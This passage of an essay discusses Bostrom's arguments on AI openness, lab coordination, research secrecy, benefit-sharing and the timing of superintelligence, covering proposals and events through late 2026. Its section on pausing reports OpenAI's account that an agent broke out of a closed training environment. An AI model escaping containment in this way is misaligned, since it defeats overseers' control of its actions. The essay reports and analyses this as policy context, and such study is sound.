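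Nielsen similarly asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. Companies such as Apple have more information about him than the East German secret police had about most citizens, and he is surprised by how little harm they seem to have done with it. But Apple has competitors and is subject to courts, while a world government would have no outside restraint.

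In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasize its Orwellian character. He compares a benign version to a village or kibbutz, where people know what their neighbours are like and a fraudster can't just move on to the next victim. However, people under a global surveillance state could not watch each other or leave, as villagers can. Bostrom says his gut sympathies are with the individuals who "stick it to the man", but on reflection he is agnostic about what would make the future go best.

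### Who decides, and when

Even if nobody intends to abuse the system, someone has to decide whether an emergency is real. A single government could act fast, but it could also invent an emergency or mistake a harmless discovery for a deadly one. Requiring several independent parties to consent makes a false alarm less likely, but any one of them could then block a response to a real threat. Bostrom thinks the warning time could be only hours or days, for instance if a popular blogger explains how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon.

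Secrecy makes the decision harder to check. Publishing the evidence for a type 1 threat could reveal how to create it, so citizens might have to accept drastic measures without knowing why.

Waiting until the danger is obvious to everyone may not work either. Both superpowers knew during the Cold War that a nuclear exchange could destroy them, and decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom takes this as a reason not to rely on improvised cooperation. He also mentions a more hopeful case, the Montreal Protocol, in which states successfully dealt with ozone depletion. Neither case is a close match for a dangerous new invention. Giving up certain refrigerants is much easier than giving up weapons a rival might keep, and even nuclear disarmament did not have to happen within days.

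### Whether defence can come first

The hypothesis can hold even if offence has only a temporary advantage, and Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable. An invention's danger also depends on what else exists when it arrives. As Nielsen points out, fire is much easier to deal with in a society that has fire-resistant materials, firefighters and safety laws.

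Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology, Bostrom suggests better monitoring of outbreaks, improved air filtration, and having a few closely watched companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone own a machine that makes it. These measures need no world government, though a government that refused to regulate its own suppliers would leave a gap. Nielsen adds that markets provide too little protection because the benefits go to everyone, and one remedy he considers is a tax on dangerous AI. Bostrom's main reservation is that this approach can't solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully mature.

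AI could help attackers or defenders, depending partly on who gets it first. Barry found that open-weight models lag closed ones by about half a year, which could help defenders in cybersecurity. If the makers of important software can use closed models to find and repair flaws in that time, attackers with open models will find fewer of them. The advantage disappears if attackers also have access to the closed models, or if users are slow to install the repairs. Maximal openness would eliminate the head start.

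The same few months would help less in biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it reaches billions of people. An AI equally good at designing pathogens and vaccines could therefore still give attackers an advantage. Better air filters or other general protections could change that, but only if they were in place before the attack.

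In the talk, Bostrom placed dangerous inventions after the transition to advanced AI. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he says a civilization-ending invention, if there is one, would probably come from something intermediate AI makes possible, such as a tool for designing bioweapons. It could then arrive before any superintelligence that might help with defence. This gives some support to faster AI development, since he also thinks advanced AI, if it goes well, could protect against many other catastrophic risks. But faster development would also bring the intermediate systems sooner, leaving less time to build defences against them.

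## Open now, cooperative later: the recommendations and what became of them

Although Bostrom had argued that openness shortens the lead, he recommended "openness for now" on his final slide. There he also called for conditional stabilization and listed three foundations for "a collaborative approach later". Trusted leading groups should coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. Developers should gain the ability to keep science and algorithms private until sharing is safe. They should also credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence.

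### Why early openness may cost little

The words "for now" matter because information spreads even when labs try to keep it secret. In the openness paper, Bostrom argues that if the critical stage of AI development is reasonably far off, whatever a lab publishes today would probably have become common knowledge by then anyway. Suppose rivals need three years to rediscover a secret method or learn it from former employees. Publishing the method now makes no difference to the lab's lead at the critical stage if that stage is ten years away, but if it is two years away, the lab gives up an advantage it would still have had.

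The benefits of openness are immediate, since more people can use the methods and fewer researchers duplicate each other's work. One drawback, even if the critical stage is far off, is that openness may bring advanced AI sooner, while safety research gains less from extra openness because most of it is already public. Bostrom considers this effect fairly weak, since a little more openness would change the speed of development only modestly.

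It is harder to know when the period of openness should end. A lab that waits for clear signs of the critical stage will already have published its ideas from the previous few years, the ones that would not have spread otherwise.

Bostrom himself also points out that a lab that keeps the option of closing later has not credibly promised to share anything. This weakens one of the main reasons to favour openness, the hope that it will stop anyone from monopolizing advanced AI. He adds in a footnote that going from closed to open may be easier than the reverse. If so, a lab that starts open gives up a valuable option. A lab can publish a secret at any time but can't take a publication back, and if it closes, it may lose researchers who want to build a reputation by publishing.

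OpenAI's history suggests that a single lab can stop being open fairly easily, so its early openness is not a guarantee. OpenAI had openness in its name, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

Bostrom's verdict depends on what a lab shares:

| What a lab shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
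|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Others can use them, and outsiders can contribute |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely attractive goals gain support, and rivals trust each other more |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Societies can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Code and science | Better early than late | The benefits come at once, but late sharing shortens the lead |
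| Data | Much like code and science | Some data are private, and many data sets help with only one application |

Openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to take control of a lab's systems, but openness about code makes it harder. If many groups around the world use the same code, there is much less to take over.

### Coordinating or pooling research

When leading developers cooperate, the time they can spend on safety depends on their lead over everyone else. Suppose three labs are each a month apart, and a fourth is eight months behind the third. Acting alone, the leader can spend only a month on safety before someone catches up. If all three stop together, even the slowest of them has eight months. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so an agreement among the makers of closed models would not give them much more time than that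 unless the makers of open ones joined.

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself decides, however, whether a rival shares its values and how close it is. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) says that commitments to step aside for a competitor can complicate selling an AI company's shares to the public.

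Competition law is a more immediate obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to a slowdown by publicly supporting one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

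The companies' proposals became more specific in late November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate promises may look safer under competition law than a contract, but they could still be a legal risk because the subscribers' lawsuit is based on public statements.

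On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their OpenAI piece, *People must remain in control of the future*, also praises competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. They therefore want rivals to coordinate, but do not propose the pooling that Bostrom considered ideal.

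They suggest measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the average of −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value that labs agree not to go below.

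Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures for *L* and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he objects that *L* measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and omits the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems. Labs at the limit could make their models more capable by doing more of this later training. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

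Even a perfect measure would not settle how to enforce a limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Bostrom partly answers the second question in the openness paper, where he suggests that a trusted neutral party could monitor several organisations, help them coordinate at key moments and perhaps settle disputes. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, but Anthropic is inviting them voluntarily and can presumably withdraw the invitation.

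OpenAI also says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of a closed training environment. If so, a lab with close rivals can still pause for a while. This is the company's own account, in a post calling for rules that would also bind its competitors, but if Bostrom's argument is right, pausing would put a lab at a competitive disadvantage.

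Full pooling has made less progress. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases its model on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a satellite network and gave member countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. On this view, most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly on AGI while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Bostrom points out that a joint project does not create a monopoly by itself. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat, and several other countries launched their own satellites.

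### Keeping science and algorithms back

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns, but that sharing safety research would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice from a year earlier, though there is no evidence that his talk influenced the charter. The labs did become more secretive, but they had commercial reasons to do so regardless of whether secrecy improved safety.

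Secrecy about science can also limit openness about safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason on Bostrom's account, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

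Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld discoveries their models had helped make. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

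Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The two decisions fit the sensible rule of publishing a weakness when attackers can't use it and holding it back when they might.

Bostrom's phrase "until it is safe to do so" has a fairly clear meaning here. The findings will lose most of their danger once the world has moved to post-quantum cryptography, although attackers could still read old messages they had stored. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. There is no similar date for a better AI training method, which someone could use to build a dangerous system for as long as control methods remain inadequate.

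The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune that such research should continue, with careful disclosure, because slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She objects to halting research, which goes further than withholding results, but her reasoning also suggests a limit to what secrecy can achieve. If two labs separately found serious weaknesses within months of each other, a third may soon do the same, and secrecy may give defenders only enough time to start responding.

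Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether officials and companies are acting wisely. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. A government could publish its criteria for withholding research, and name an independent body to review individual decisions, without revealing dangerous details such as methods of attack.

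### Sharing benefits and influence

A developer that expects a share of a rival's success has less reason to take risks to beat it. But once the winner has a superintelligent system, it may no longer want to share its gains, and courts and governments may be too weak to enforce its promise to do so.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), published by Bostrom's institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that companies commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinary profits from AI. The commitment could apply once a company's annual profits reach 1 per cent of world output, which would now be more than $1 trillion. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely would expect to give up little by signing, so it makes sense to ask before anyone knows which company will earn them. But the clause would only distribute money, and the company would keep control of its AI.

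Companies can also renegotiate their promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025 and instead gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. The public had no vote on this exchange, which may or may not have been good for them.

Under Bostrom's 2025 proposal, open global investment, one or more AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the leading project will feel less need to race or sabotage it. Influential people who own shares would also have a personal reason to defend everyone's property rights. In the openness paper, he had already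 mentioned cross-holdings of stock as a way to align developers' incentives.

He also suggests stronger safeguards. A company could place data centres in several countries, or it could give cryptographic keys to a group of foreign governments and design its data centres to run only while enough of those governments keep sending approval. If the host government broke its promises, the foreign governments could together shut the data centres down.

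Bostrom estimates that his plan would be slightly fairer than a project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, owned the whole project equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and under Bostrom's plan people with no savings would own nothing unless a government or charity held shares for them.

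Influence could be even less equal than profit. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while shares in another class, which might go to founders, carry a thousand. If the founders' shares made up 1 per cent of the total and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. A company could in this way share its profits with the whole world without giving up control. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and says votes should ideally be widely distributed.

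*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects several objections, including that China restricts foreign investment and that even the US may be unable to credibly promise not to seize a company. Bostrom replies that this concerns whether the plan is likely to be adopted, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for US bonds shows investors still trust the country. The first part of the reply is not very convincing, because rivals will race less only if they believe the promise. The second compares routine debt with control of a technology that could decide who holds power. Bostrom says that shares would certainly not be enough at present to make US rivals give up their projects.

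Wei Dai objects that the plan rewards the heads of AI labs and early investors for increasing the risk to everyone else. Bostrom answers that societies do not currently tax people for creating such risks and that punishing them retroactively might be a mistake. He thinks praise and blame are better tools, but says higher taxes would be compatible with the plan as long as they did not approach 100 per cent.

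In the proposal, Bostrom changes his view of what should be kept open. In 2017 he thought that pooling research would be ideal. He now worries that an international laboratory, with staff from all over the world, would struggle to keep its code and discoveries secret, and he wants to spread the benefits through shareholding. He takes no side on whether there should be one leading company or several, although he repeats his earlier argument that a frontrunner may need room to pause. Introducing the model on the online forum LessWrong, he calls it "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with very high conviction.

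### Speed and the people alive now

Bostrom's latest work on timing, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is more favourable to speed. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy rises whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

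These thresholds apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but developers can also wait for better safety methods. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value every year, while 2.5 per cent of people die each year from ordinary causes. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, which easily outweighs the deaths. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year cuts it by only 1 point, too little to justify the deaths. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches just under 20 per cent, after about nine years. In Bostrom's own models, the best delay is similarly less than ten years in most cases, but longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

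For someone who cares only about the survival of civilization, the downside of waiting is instead the chance that something other than AI destroys it first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year and a successful launch would remove it, waiting is better until the risk from AI falls below 1 per cent. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, that takes almost 38 years.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the discussion of the paper, a reply apparently by Bostrom says that he would not endorse its stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible moral view. Bostrom explains in the preamble to the online version that he had also planned to analyse the interests of future generations, but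 left this for later work that "might never get done". The paper is therefore not his final verdict on timing, though publishing only this half has given the case for speed more prominence.

Giving more weight to people alive now also strengthens the case for openness. Openness may bring the benefits of AI sooner, and by making the race closer, it makes it more likely that many people will share in them. Bostrom notes in the openness paper that getting some share of an enormously rich future may matter far more to a person than how large that share is.

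But even on this view, complete openness could be a mistake near the end. For many of the cases he models in 2026, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A developer can pause only if it has a sufficient lead or its rivals agree to pause too.
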